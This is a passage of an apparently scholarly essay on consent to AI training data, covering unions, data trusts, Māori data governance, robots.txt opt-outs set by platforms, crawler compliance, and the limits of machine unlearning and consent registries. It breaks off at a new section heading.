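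### Unions, trusts and assemblies

Performers often appear in recordings that others own, and their unions can bargain for them. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA went on strike for 118 days in 2023, partly over AI. The resulting agreement required film and television producers to get an actor's consent before creating a digital replica of her and to give a reasonably specific description of its intended use, but it did not ban training on existing films.

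About 78 percent of voting members approved the agreement, on a turnout of 38 percent. Under American labour law, it also bound members who voted against it or didn't vote. Binding them is less troubling because the union negotiated minimum terms and left each actor to decide whether to let a producer copy her. An actor who thought the terms too weak could still refuse a replica, though she might lose the part.

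People who aren't authors or performers have no such organisation. One proposal is a *data trust*, in which they give control of their data rights to a trustee who is legally required to act in their interests. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an influential version by the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence. They want many trusts with different terms, so that people can choose one and switch to another if they disagree with it. The wedding guest might join a trust that refuses all commercial training, while the couple join one that allows it for a fee.

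The two trustees would then have the same disagreement about the photograph as their members. They might settle it with less effort, because they could agree on one rule for every picture their members share. But a trustee can only exercise rights that its members have, and can't make a crawler's operator negotiate unless the law requires the operator to. *Terms of Care* (2026), which examines data governance by disability communities, adds that trusts face serious legal and practical obstacles and may reinforce existing imbalances of power.

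It also discusses *data cooperatives*, whose members pool their data and decide together who may use it. Members have more direct control than the beneficiaries of a trust, but a majority can still outvote someone with more at stake, such as a member whose very rare condition makes her easier to recognise in anonymised records. Letting her keep her own data out would protect her without stopping the others from sharing theirs.

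Kyi and colleagues propose *consent assemblies*, in which randomly selected people resembling the affected population would hear from different sides, discuss a proposed use of data and decide whether to permit it and on what conditions. Training generative models is one of their two examples. The idea draws on citizens' assemblies such as those Ireland held before its referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion. Nobody has yet tested a consent assembly, and they present it as a design for further research.

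An assembly could handle data about people who can't be found or who have no organisation to join. It would probably understand their worries better than a developer does, but those people wouldn't have chosen it. Like a review board that waives consent, it couldn't release the developer from a duty owed to a stranger in a photograph. Ireland's assemblies avoided this difficulty because they made recommendations and the voters decided.

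### Indigenous data governance

The groups discussed so far mostly pool rights that belong to individuals. Many Indigenous peoples instead claim that some information belongs to the community itself. On this view, no member can give away a tribe's genealogy or origin story alone, because it is more than the members' combined personal data. The Havasupai raised a version of this objection when researchers used some members' blood to study the whole tribe's ancestry.

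The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019. Broadly, Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and have authority over its use, and those who use it should be accountable to them and put their rights and wellbeing first. The principles respond to a movement for open research data that focuses on making data easy to find and reuse but doesn't address who should decide how it is used.

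Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, has tried to put similar ideas into practice. It has built speech tools for te reo Māori, the Māori language, from an archive of about 1,000 hours of recordings made over more than 30 years. The Spinoff reports that Te Hiku uses only material that people contributed with full consent, and that the contributors keep ownership. Its *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) licence, which Kukutai (2024) calls a stewardship licence, covers its apps and the interface through which one of them processes speech. The licence prohibits using these tools for purposes such as discrimination.

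Te Hiku therefore seeks consent from both the individual speaker and, through its licence, the community's guardian. Under an open licence, by contrast, a speaker's permission would let any company use her recording. The arrangement also differs from a pure community veto, since the speaker must agree before Te Hiku uses her voice. On data.govt.nz, New Zealand's government similarly advises businesses not to train AI on Māori data without explicit permission. It notes that many Māori see data as belonging also to their whānau (extended family), hapū (clan) and iwi (tribe).

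Who gave Te Hiku authority to act as guardian? *Teaching the machines to speak* (Harley, 2025) notes that its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, also chairs the tribal assembly of Te Aupōuri, one of the iwi in the region. He therefore has a stronger claim to speak for Te Aupōuri than a technology company would, but he doesn't represent every iwi, and te reo Māori belongs to all of them. A licence over recordings that people gave to Te Hiku is easier to justify than one person's decision about the whole language would be.

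Suppose a Māori speaker wants to sell a foreign developer recordings of herself reading the news. She could argue that her voice is hers to license. Shedlock, a Māori interviewee, told The Spinoff that individual ownership of data is a "very Pākehā" idea, meaning typical of New Zealanders of European descent. If she recorded her family's genealogy, her relatives would have a good case for stopping her, because the family holds that information in common. Their case against a recording of the weather forecast is much weaker, though they might still worry that a foreign company will profit from the language and give its speakers nothing in return.

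Suppose an iwi's leaders want to license an archive and one contributor refuses. The leaders may have authority over the stories in it, but her recorded voice identifies her, and the community's claim to the stories does not cancel her claim to her voice. They could ask another speaker to record the same stories. If she is the last person who knows one of them, her refusal could keep it out of the language tools her grandchildren will use, and the leaders would have to persuade her.

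## Whose decision present opt-outs record

An iwi's leaders can ask a reluctant storyteller what would change her mind, but a crawler can only read the instructions a website provides, usually in a robots.txt file. A refusal there may not be the author's own, though it is easy to assume it is. EU copyright law rests on a similar assumption, because it gives the rightholder the power to reserve a work against text and data mining.

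Many people who publish on the web have never written a robots.txt file. Their shop system, website builder or hosting company often generates one for them. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), a survey of 569 start-ups' websites, found that 467 of the sites' robots.txt files named no AI crawler. It describes the file as a preference "written by the operator or by a platform on the operator's behalf". Someone who reads only the file can't easily tell which of them wrote it.

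### Platforms that write the refusal

*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) tries to identify who set each opt-out. In October 2026 Lawenda's crawler visited every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists derived from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. It reached 3,445,751 sites. A site counted as opting out if its robots.txt file barred a named generative AI crawler from the whole site, or if it carried another signal against training or text and data mining. Lawenda did not count files that bar every crawler, because they aren't specific to AI.

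Lawenda then compared the files with templates. Shop systems and hosting companies generate files with recognisable features, such as the paths to a shopping cart, and their help pages often explain which settings are on by default. If a file matched a template that already contained the refusal, Lawenda classed the refusal as a vendor's default, or as a vendor's option if the owner had to switch it on. Some files matched no template but were identical, byte for byte, on at least two sites, so they probably came from a plugin or a copied list. Lawenda classed the remaining files as individual, meaning written for one site.

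About 1.3 percent of sites (45,837) opted out. The rate ranged from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic. Platform and hosting defaults accounted for 78 percent of Czech opt-outs and 71 percent of Slovak ones, but only 15 to 20 percent in the other three countries.

Lawenda calls a signal that a platform sets on behalf of its users *delegated consent*. The term slightly overstates the users' role, because people normally delegate a decision by asking someone else to make it, and many of these users may not know there was a decision to make.

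The starting position of a setting made an enormous difference:

| Vendor's setting | Starting position | Share of the vendor's sites that refuse training |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, a Polish shop system | Refuses | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, a shop system, in the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary | Refuses | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Off | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace, a website builder | Off | 0.19% |

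Mike Minton predicted that nobody would opt in to training on Twitch. Hardly anyone opts out either when it means finding a switch.

One company can greatly affect a country's opt-out rate. Of every 10,000 Czech sites that Lawenda reached, 382 opted out, and about 298 of those were shops using Shoptet's template. Without the Shoptet shops' opt-outs, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82 percent to 0.84 percent, close to Germany's, and Slovakia's would fall from 2.94 percent to 0.88 percent. This assumes that none of the shops would have opted out on their own. In a statistical comparison, platforms accounted for 90 percent of the gap between the Czech Republic and Germany and 84 percent of the gap between Slovakia and Germany.

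Shoptet seems to have introduced the line between mid-August and mid-September 2026, when it appeared in 23 of the 25 shops' files that Lawenda checked using archived copies. Measured Czech opt-outs would presumably have more than quadrupled between July and October, though most of the merchants need not have done anything. Someone comparing the two figures might have mistaken the increase for Czech businesses turning against AI.

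Lawenda confirmed the default by opening a trial shop in November, which already had a line refusing training. It is unclear why almost 40 percent of Czech Shoptet shops have no such line, since it would be surprising if so many merchants had removed it within weeks. About 1 percent of the shops have a line permitting every use, which someone probably chose.

Even the individual files aren't all the work of site owners. In a sample that Lawenda had labelled, 43 percent appeared computer-generated. Ignoring trivial differences between files, such as the site's own name, reduced individual opt-outs to between 0.23 and 0.44 percent of the sites reached.

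### Refusals missing from Common Crawl

Lists derived from Common Crawl are a poor way to find out how many sites refuse crawlers. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, so a site that bars CCBot rarely enters the archive or appears on a list made from it.

Slovakia's domain registry publishes all 493,505 .sk domain names, so Lawenda could draw 10,000 at random and measure the error from relying on the Common Crawl list. Of the 7,787 sites that answered, 4.30 percent opted out. The rate was 2.94 percent for sites on the list and 4.78 percent for sites missing from it. The difference is explained by sites that bar Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, which made up 0.35 percent of the listed sites and 2.75 percent of the missing ones. Relying on the list alone would therefore have understated the Slovak opt-out rate by about a third.

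Platforms also had less influence than the list suggested. Vendor defaults produced 71 percent of opt-outs on the list but 30 percent in the random sample, while the share from individual files rose from 22 to 47 percent. Shoptet's line doesn't bar CCBot, so its shops stay in the archive, while owners who block CCBot themselves drop out of it. The Czech figure of 78 percent is probably too high for the same reason, but nobody can calculate by how much because the other four registries don't publish their lists.

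The study also covers only one month, and it can't detect sites that block AI crawlers at the network level without mentioning them in a file. It identifies one German hosting company's sites only by the file that contains the refusal, so it can't show how many of that company's customers removed it. Lawenda tested the classification on 300 sites and found one error, though a language model had supplied the labels for the comparison.

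The study's most important limit is that Lawenda didn't ask owners what they wanted. The study shows who wrote the refusal but not whether owners agree with it, because a merchant who read about Shoptet's setting and was glad of it has the same file as one who has never opened the settings page.

### What artists want and what they can set

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, surveyed 203 artists who share their work online, most of whom earn money from it. More than 97 percent said they would like a way to block AI crawlers from their sites, but 59 percent had never heard of robots.txt. After the researchers explained it, three-quarters of those who understood said they were likely to use it.

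Of the 38 artists who had their own websites and had already heard of robots.txt, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how. Nine said they had no control over the file.

Liu and colleagues then examined 1,182 websites belonging to members of two American artists' associations. Most used one of a few hosting services, and only the paid version of Wix let customers edit robots.txt directly. None of the Wix customers had done so, and the researchers themselves found the editing page confusing. ArtStation, which hosts many artists' portfolios, offered no way to change the file and did not refuse AI crawlers. Carbonmade, a smaller service, refused two AI crawlers for all its customers. Two illustrators with the same opinion of AI could therefore send opposite signals by using different portfolio sites.

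Only 17 percent of artists using Squarespace had turned on its simple opt-out switch. Liu and colleagues contrast this with the 75 percent who said they would probably use robots.txt, and attribute the gap to poor awareness and bad design. The gap is real, but its size is hard to measure because the two figures come from different groups of artists. The survey also spread through artists' own networks and probably attracted people worried about AI. Of the 169 artists who had already taken some precaution, 71 percent used Glaze, a tool that alters pictures to make their style harder for AI to copy.

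Artists in the American directories used Squarespace's switch about 90 times as often as Lawenda found Squarespace customers in general did in the five European countries. The studies covered different places and years, but the comparison suggests that people with a strong reason to refuse are much more likely to find the setting. An opt-out that someone had to switch on is therefore good evidence of a decision, but its absence is weak evidence of anything, since most of the artists on Squarespace hadn't used the switch either.

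### Copyright notices, watermarks and terms

Authors can also attach a message, such as a copyright notice, to the work itself. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for copyright notices in DataComp CommonPool, the image collection in which an earlier audit had found passports and résumés. They searched the entries with English captions in the two smallest versions of the collection, checking the captions, any writing visible in the pictures, and the copyright field of each file's metadata.

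In the larger of the two versions, about 2.55 percent of the images the researchers could download had a notice, which implies some 122 million in the full collection. Roughly nine in ten of these were in the metadata, where someone looking at the picture wouldn't see them. The researchers also checked 955 random images by eye and found watermarks on 106, so they estimate that 9 to 13 percent of the collection is watermarked. The best of the four software detectors they tried missed about two in five watermarked images, and half of the images it flagged had no watermark.

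These marks usually reflect the author's decision more directly than a robots.txt file does, and they can stay with a picture when someone copies it to another site. But they aren't refusals of AI training. A photographer who set her camera in 2012 to write her name into every file was claiming the pictures as hers, and might not mind a model learning from them. A picture agency, rather than the photographer, may have added a watermark for its own reasons.

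Lee and colleagues also read the terms of the 50 web domains that supplied the most images. About 60 percent of the images from these domains came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping. However, CommonPool records the address of the image file, not of the page where it appeared. If a photographer's website stored its pictures on Amazon's servers, the researchers would have found Amazon's terms. Nearly half of the images came from hosting services or networks that deliver files for other websites, so the terms often belonged to a company with no connection to the picture.

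The researchers also acknowledge that they couldn't trace who owned each image, so they treated whoever had put it on a web page as the "data owner" and assumed that this person had respected the copyright. A fan who posts an illustrator's drawing on a blog would count as its owner.

Terms and robots.txt files can also contradict each other on the same site. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains that had supplied three large collections of training text, using archived pages from 2016 to April 2024. In one collection, C4, about 5 percent of the text came from sites whose robots.txt files completely barred at least one major AI or archive crawler, while 45 percent came from sites whose terms restricted crawling. A developer who obeyed only robots.txt would have used much of the text that the sites' terms restricted.

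Some of the files contained mistakes. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5 percent of sites barred crawlers called "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", which Anthropic said were not its own, but did not bar ClaudeBot, the crawler it did use. Whoever wrote those files almost certainly wanted to refuse Anthropic but used the wrong name.

*Consent in Crisis* set out to measure the intentions of website administrators, which is what these documents can reveal. Administrators aren't necessarily authors, and Keller (2026) similarly notes in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* that publishers and site owners often don't hold the rights to what they publish.

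The difference became obvious when publishers started selling data. Liu and colleagues report that 484 popular sites removed their restrictions on OpenAI's training crawler between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to companies that had announced licensing deals with OpenAI, including the owner of Stack Overflow. That company had chosen to restrict the crawler, and it lifted the restriction when OpenAI paid. Nothing suggests that Stack Overflow's contributors had changed their minds, and some were deleting their answers in protest.

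### Whether crawlers obey

Liu and colleagues also tested whether crawlers obey robots.txt by setting up two websites that disallowed AI crawlers and monitoring them for six months. Most of the large developers' training crawlers complied, but the one belonging to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, read the file and collected the pages anyway. Small add-on tools that fetch pages for chatbot users complied much less often, and most never checked the file. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* cites a controlled study in which compliance varied with the type of crawler and fell as the instructions became stricter.

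Companies also disagree about when robots.txt applies. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) compares their policies on pages that an assistant fetches to answer a user's question. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply, because a person started the request, whereas Anthropic says its bots respect the file in these cases too. Such a fetch isn't training, but a developer that trains on users' conversations might also train on part of the fetched page.

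Some site operators block AI crawlers instead of relying on requests in robots.txt. When Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular websites under two crawler names associated with Anthropic, 1,433 sites blocked them, and only 35 of those also refused them in robots.txt. Blocking is more effective than a request, but it depends even more on whoever runs the server, so an artist with a page on someone else's site can't do it.

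### Protection, or a decision made for the owner

A default refusal may protect people who would refuse if they understood the choice. The artists are the best example, because nearly all of them wanted to block AI crawlers and few had managed to. Even large businesses make mistakes. In 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, reported that only 37 percent of its 10,000 most popular domains had a robots.txt file. Files that barred OpenAI's crawler often did not bar its competitors', which Cloudflare took as a sign that owners wanted to refuse training but had set up the file incorrectly.

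Wrongly permitting training is also harder to undo than wrongly refusing it. If a shop system refuses training for a merchant who would have agreed, she can change the setting and a developer can collect her pages next month. But a merchant who would have refused may not find out that the system permitted training until a developer has already copied everything.

But a merchant's interests aren't the same as an illustrator's. Someone who sells bicycle parts may be delighted if a chatbot can describe her stock, and Liu and colleagues found shopping sites among those that explicitly invited AI crawlers, possibly to attract more customers. IdoSell blocks AI crawlers by default, so a merchant who doesn't change the setting may lose sales without knowing it. Shoptet's default is more careful, allowing search engines, leaving the use of pages in AI answers unset, and refusing only training.

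The company that picks the default may also have its own interests. In July 2026, Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* announced that the company would block training crawlers by default on new customers' pages that carry advertisements. Cloudflare later changed the plan. According to PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*, new customers can state that they earn money from pages with advertising, and the default for those who say so is to refuse training. This is better than a blanket default because it depends on something the customer has told the company. Still, Cloudflare has been testing a system that charges crawlers for access, and Keller worries that such companies are becoming gatekeepers that can set the signal, enforce it and collect the money.

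A default refusal that someone never changed is no better evidence of what they want than a default permission they never changed. If Twitch's streamers didn't consent by leaving a switch alone, then Shoptet's merchants didn't refuse by leaving theirs. The case for refusing by default has to rest on the harm mistakes would do and on what people would probably choose, and nobody has established what online shop owners would choose. Lawenda suggests that platforms could tell owners about the default, or ask them for a choice when they sign up. Asking would produce the clearest evidence, but it would add a question that people may click through.

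The legal effect of a default is unsettled. The EU directive requires that rightholders have "expressly reserved" the use. Cloudflare has published standard wording for robots.txt files stating that any restriction in the file is an express reservation under Article 4. But Cloudflare's wording can't give a site owner rights over content that someone else owns, such as the manufacturers' photographs that many shops display.

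The Hamburg appeal court let the photographer Robert Kneschke rely on his agency's ban because he had used the agency to market his pictures. A shop system has a much looser connection with its merchants' photographs, since it supplies software and doesn't license pictures for them. A merchant could reply that she chose the system, could have changed the setting, and is content for the setting to count as her decision. That argument seems reasonable if she knew about the setting, but it is harder to make if she learned of it from her lawyer after a developer had copied her pages.

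If courts disregarded defaults, most of the Czech opt-outs on Lawenda's list would lose their effect, including those of merchants who had seen the setting and approved of it. A developer can't tell from the files which merchants did so, so the cautious course is to obey every refusal.

### The people on the page

None of these studies measured what the people depicted want. Liu and colleagues surveyed artists, not the people who posed for them. The copyright notices Lee and colleagues counted typically name a photographer or a company, not the person photographed. Lawenda traced refusals to platforms and site owners. A refusal an owner typed by hand is no better evidence of what the people pictured on the site want than one Shoptet inserted.

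A robots.txt file lists crawlers and the parts of a site they may visit. It has no place to record the wishes of the people depicted on the site. A school could use the file to keep crawlers out of a folder of class photographs, but the decision would be the school's, and a parent who objected would have to persuade the school to do so. If the file permits everything, no one can tell from it whether the children or their parents agree.

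People depicted on a page can benefit when someone else opts it out of AI training. Suppose a customer of a Czech shop hosted on Shoptet posts a review with a picture of her daughter wearing a coat from the shop. Shoptet by default asks developers not to train on the page, and European regulators have suggested that developers skip sites that refuse crawlers. This gives the girl some protection, though neither she nor her mother has heard of the setting. The merchant can remove that protection by switching the setting off, for example if they think AI might increase sales.

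## Open-ended uses and withdrawal after training

Suppose a developer writes to the girl's mother and asks to train an image generator on the photograph of the coat. The mother can decide for her daughter, and nobody has set a default for her. But the developer can't tell her what people will make with the generator. If she agrees and changes her mind a year later, the developer will already have trained the generator on the photograph.

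### What people can foresee

In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue that problems like these undermine consent to AI training even when a developer asks the right person. They say people who agree to contribute their data can't meaningfully agree to everything a model may produce from it. Pistilli and Trevelin both work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

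They call the first difficulty the *scope problem*. A voice actor might record her voice for a speech generator and allow its maker to use the recordings for audiobooks. The same model could later imitate her spreading hatred, endorsing a politician or giving financial advice.

Pistilli and Trevelin's *temporality problem* is that the actor agrees once, but developers keep adjusting the model, and other developers may train on clips it has produced. They call this "consent decay", because each new use has less to do with what she agreed to. They also describe an *autonomy trap*, in which agreeing now leaves people with fewer choices later. For example, people who share their financial histories may help build a lending model that is later used to refuse them credit.

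The voice actor didn't need to predict every sentence the generator would speak in order to consent, because she agreed only to audiobooks. A political endorsement in her voice falls outside that agreement. It shows that her limits are hard to enforce, but she was still able to set them.

The argument is stronger when a developer wants to train a general-purpose model, because even the developer can't list its uses. It is also strong when a model can infer things that people never disclosed. Pistilli and Trevelin cite the American retailer Target, which used shopping patterns to work out which customers were pregnant. Someone who agrees to share a list of her purchases may not realise that it could reveal her pregnancy. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB, the European regulators' board, accepted that people may struggle to understand the range of a model's potential uses. It added that mentioning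 training in a privacy policy doesn't necessarily mean that people can expect their data to be used for it.

### Agreements about an unknown future

People regularly make binding agreements about things they can't foresee. Patients give broad consent to studies nobody has designed yet, and contracts often outlast the technology they were written for. In 1939 the composer Igor Stravinsky licensed *The Rite of Spring* to Disney for the film *Fantasia*. When Disney released the film on videocassette in 1991, the music's publisher sued. An American appeals court ruled in 1998 that the licence was broad enough to cover video.

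Wording matters a great deal in such disputes. In 2001 a New York judge refused to stop a start-up from selling e-books of novels by Kurt Vonnegut and William Styron. Their old contracts gave the publisher Random House the right to publish the novels "in book form", which the judge thought probably did not include e-books.

These cases suggest that consent need not cover every outcome in detail. A person can accept uncertainty about the outcome in return for money, or because she wants to help. But Stravinsky's licence limited the use of his music to one film, whatever people watched it on, and when a patient gives broad consent, a review board checks later studies. A mother who lets a developer train a general-purpose image generator on her daughter's photograph typically has neither safeguard.

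Open-ended consent is therefore easiest to defend when the developer says plainly that it is open-ended, sets some limits, and warns people about what they can't undo. France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, took a similar approach in a consultation draft, *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024). The CNIL said a developer need not keep identifying details in a dataset just so that people can withdraw consent later. But the developer must have told them this and obtained their informed agreement, for example by warning them when it won't be able to erase their data from the model.

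Contracts and privacy law differ most on whether people can change their minds. A contract can bind the voice actor for ten years, but if a developer relies on her consent under the GDPR, she can withdraw it for future use at any time.

### From the file to the model

Withdrawal can mean several different things once a developer has collected the data:

| What the developer does | What it achieves | What may remain |
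|---|---|---|
| Deletes the file from its dataset | Stops it from using that copy again | Existing models, and other people's copies |
| Leaves the file out of its next model | Keeps the next model from learning from the file | The current model, until the developer retires it |
| Retrains the current model without the file | Removes that file's influence | Similar material elsewhere in the data |
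| Uses *machine unlearning*, which alters the model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the file | Approximates retraining at lower cost | Traces that tests may miss |
| Blocks certain outputs | Keeps users from seeing the material | Whatever the model has learned |

Even deletion is difficult if the developer can't find the file. The CNIL wants developers that scrape the web to record the address of every page they use, so they can tell people where their data came from. A person can also help a developer find her data by supplying a photograph or an old username.

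She then has to say how much she wants removed. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) raise this difficulty in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. A developer asked to delete someone's pictures must decide whether to delete only those that show her alone, or also family photographs and pictures in which she walks past in the background. As with the wedding guest, cropping or blurring her would often be better than deleting a picture that others want to keep in the training data.

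Retraining is the most thorough remedy, and researchers often call it the "gold standard", but it can be prohibitively expensive for a large model. The CNIL suggests that developers retrain periodically, handling many requests at once, unless the burden would be disproportionate. Whether it is disproportionate depends largely on how sensitive the data is and what would happen if the model revealed it. PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR* reports that developers must use robust output filters or similar measures when retraining is disproportionate.

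A model retrained without the withdrawn material may still produce something similar to it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can draw Mickey Mouse because some of those pictures are people's own photographs of him, for example from Disney World. A model might likewise guess a woman's illness by combining what it has learned about similar people with details that a user types in.

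Whether this matters depends on why she withdrew. If she objected to a developer using her data without permission, retraining gives her what she asked for, even if the model can still make guesses about her. If she fears that strangers will learn about her illness, an output filter may help her more. But a filter has to recognise what it should block, so the developer may need to keep the information she wanted deleted.

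Acting before training avoids most of these problems. The CNIL and the European regulators' board both recommend a waiting period before training, which helps people who know about the dataset and already have a reason to worry. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a man called Bob, whose personal information comes out of a model only after the developer has processed all deletion requests and published the model. Bob has little reason to object during the waiting period, and by the time he has one, it is too late.

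### How well unlearning works

Researchers have often tested unlearning by asking a model about the deleted material and checking only its most likely answer. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a user who repeats a question can get different answers. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the supposedly forgotten information came back when the same question was asked repeatedly.

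They used a standard test involving 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 questions and answers about their life and work. They started with a small language model that had learned about all the authors, and tried to make it forget 20 of them. Then they generated 200 answers to each question about those 20, while software judged whether each answer gave away the correct information. From this they estimated the average chance that a user would see at least one revealing answer:

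| Model | After one answer | After 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| After negative preference optimisation (NPO), a common unlearning method | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| After RULE, the researchers' own method | 0.1% | 4.1% |

The retrained model was not trained on the 20 authors, so its 62.2 percent presumably reflects lucky guesses, for example about an author's field. That makes it the right comparison for the others. After 128 answers, NPO had closed only about half the gap between the original model and the retrained one.

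RULE repeatedly questions the model during unlearning, picks out the answers that leak information, and trains the model against those as well. It prevented leaks very effectively here but scored far below the retrained model. A model not trained on data about the authors would guess correctly more often, so RULE seems to have taught this one to avoid the right answers. Avoiding them helps someone who wants to keep a fact private, but it differs from behaving as if the model had never seen the data. RULE also did less well on questions about BBC news articles, where its leakage score, based on overlapping words, rose from 0.15 for one answer to 0.68 for 128.

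Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, set a stricter test. They gave small models additional training on 1,000 records, then tried to remove 200 of them with three unlearning methods. To pass, a model had to meet three conditions:

- A standard test could not tell the removed records from records the model had never trained on.
- The model had moved at least halfway towards a retrained model on the removed records, without changing much on the others.
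- It still predicted other text almost as well as before.

In the main experiment, which used abstracts of scientific papers, the retrained model passed every time. None of the three methods passed at any setting Gulati and Wunder tried. Gentle settings removed too little, while aggressive ones damaged the model. Four settings of one method met the first condition on average, but they made the model's predictions of the text it was supposed to retain at least twelve times worse on a standard measure. A developer that checked only the first condition would have missed this damage and concluded that the method had successfully removed the data.

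The first condition can also mislead in the other direction. When Gulati and Wunder used a collection of book excerpts, even models they had retrained without the removed records failed the standard test. In one case they traced the failure to the comparison texts, which came from different kinds of books. When they used comparison texts from the same kinds of books, the retrained model passed.

Both studies used small models and removed material that the researchers had added in a separate, later round of training. A photograph from a web crawl normally enters a large model during its main training, which outsiders can't easily rerun to check. Better methods may well come, and RULE shows that researchers can make leaks much rarer. But for now, a developer that promises to make a large model forget one person would have trouble proving that it had done so.

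*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) argues that developers owe people this proof, because a deletion request means little if nobody can verify the result. But any measurement that distinguishes the deleted data from everything else could also help an outsider work out whose data the developer deleted.

Deletion can also expose the people who stay. Suppose a website publishes its members' median salary and updates it whenever someone leaves. A person who had registered many fake accounts with very high salaries could delete them one at a time and work out other members' salaries as the median moved. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that for some tasks, an attacker who controls a few participants can reconstruct nearly all the training data in a similar way, even if the developer retrains perfectly after each request. Few developers update a large model after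 every request, and grouping requests probably reduces this danger as well as the cost.

### Copies and later models

In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) write that modern AI products also keep information outside the model, in search indexes, temporary stores and the long-term memories of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for users. A product could still look up a phone number in one of these places after a developer had removed it from the model. Xu and colleagues therefore want developers to test the whole product, and to test it again after later updates.

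Other organisations may have copies too. The GDPR requires a company that erases personal data to notify everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The CNIL recommends that developers record who downloads a dataset and contractually require those users to carry out later deletions. A developer that has published a dataset or model for anyone to download may not know who has copies, and it can't delete those copies itself.

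A second company could use the speech generator to produce thousands of hours of artificial speech and train a new model on it. That company would have none of the voice actor's recordings to delete, though its model might still have picked up something of how she speaks. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* that the original rightholders become untraceable after a few such rounds.

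It is hard to say how far her claim should extend. She has much the same complaint as before if the new model can imitate her recognisably, but deleting the model for her sake would be excessive if it has learned from her recordings only how English speakers pause at commas.

### Asking when someone uses the model

Hutiri and colleagues propose asking for permission again when someone uses a model. They work at Sony AI, whose parent group also owns a major record company, and they illustrate the idea with music. Rightholders would enter their conditions in a *consent registry*, and could change them, withdraw them or set an end date. Anyone not in the registry would count as having refused.

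Suppose a user asks a music generator to create a song from "Rolling in the Deep" with the voice of the musician Grimes. One AI agent interprets the request and identifies the song and the singer. A second agent looks both up in the registry and checks the request against their conditions. The song isn't registered, so nobody may use it. Grimes is registered, but she allows people to combine her voice only with their own original material. The system rejects the request and suggests that the user upload a song of their own. If the request had met the conditions, the system would have generated the song and recorded the use so that Grimes could be credited and paid.

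The conditions in this example come from a pilot that Grimes ran with two music companies, but Hutiri and colleagues haven't shown that the full system works. They acknowledge that it needs a way to settle conflicts between rightholders in the same song, that someone has to run the registry across different legal systems, and that users will try to trick the system. Famous musicians would benefit most, because users ask for them by name.

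The proposal addresses the scope problem well, because the voice actor could allow audiobooks and refuse political endorsements without having to imagine every possible use in advance. Withdrawal would also be simple, since the next request for her voice would fail. But someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer could bypass the registry.

A registry does much less for people whose data developers have already used in training. It can stop users from asking for Grimes by name, but it doesn't remove what the model has learned from her recordings. If a user asks for "a dreamy electronic song with a high female voice", the request doesn't name anyone to look up. Hutiri and colleagues accept that their system can't obtain consent for whole genres. They also note that many artists oppose any use of AI in their field, and for those artists a registry of conditions is only another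 place to record their refusal.

The girl in the coat would gain almost nothing, because nobody would ask an image generator for her by name, so the system would never check her mother's conditions. People like her depend on the decision made before training.

### What each party can take back

A host can stop a data feed by cutting off the developer's access. The contract determines what happens to posts the host has already delivered. Reddit, for example, requires its partners to delete posts that users have removed. Deleting posts from a dataset doesn't change a model already trained on them, so a host that wants its partners to retrain or retire a model should put that in the contract before it delivers anything.

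An author can end a licence only as its terms allow. HarperCollins offered its authors a three-year licence. When a licence like that expires, the developer presumably can't train on the book again, but the author would need to check whether the developer may keep selling models it has already trained. Authors may achieve more by withdrawing together. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* gives the example of a language model trained on novels by members of a romance authors' guild. If the whole guild withdrew, the developer might lose much of what it was selling.

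A subject in the EU may have a right to erasure that doesn't depend on any contract. The right applies, for example, if she withdraws the consent a developer relied on and the developer has no other legal ground for using her data, or if the developer used her data unlawfully. According to the National Law Review, the CNIL holds that such rights cover datasets and models, unless a model is anonymous. If the girl's mother had sold the developer a five-year copyright licence for the photograph she took, the licence would bind her as the photograph's author, but she could still withdraw the consent she gave on her daughter's behalf.

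Regulators can go further than any individual. Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal* (2024) lists the measures that the EDPB's opinion allows when a developer has trained on personal data unlawfully. They range from a fine to an order, if proportionate, to erase the whole dataset or even the model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition models it had built from its users' pictures. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but Xu and colleagues note that the decision was later set aside in court.

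The girl's mother knows which developer to write to because it asked her first. She may never learn whether other developers crawled the shop's page.

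## What a legitimate consent signal would have to contain

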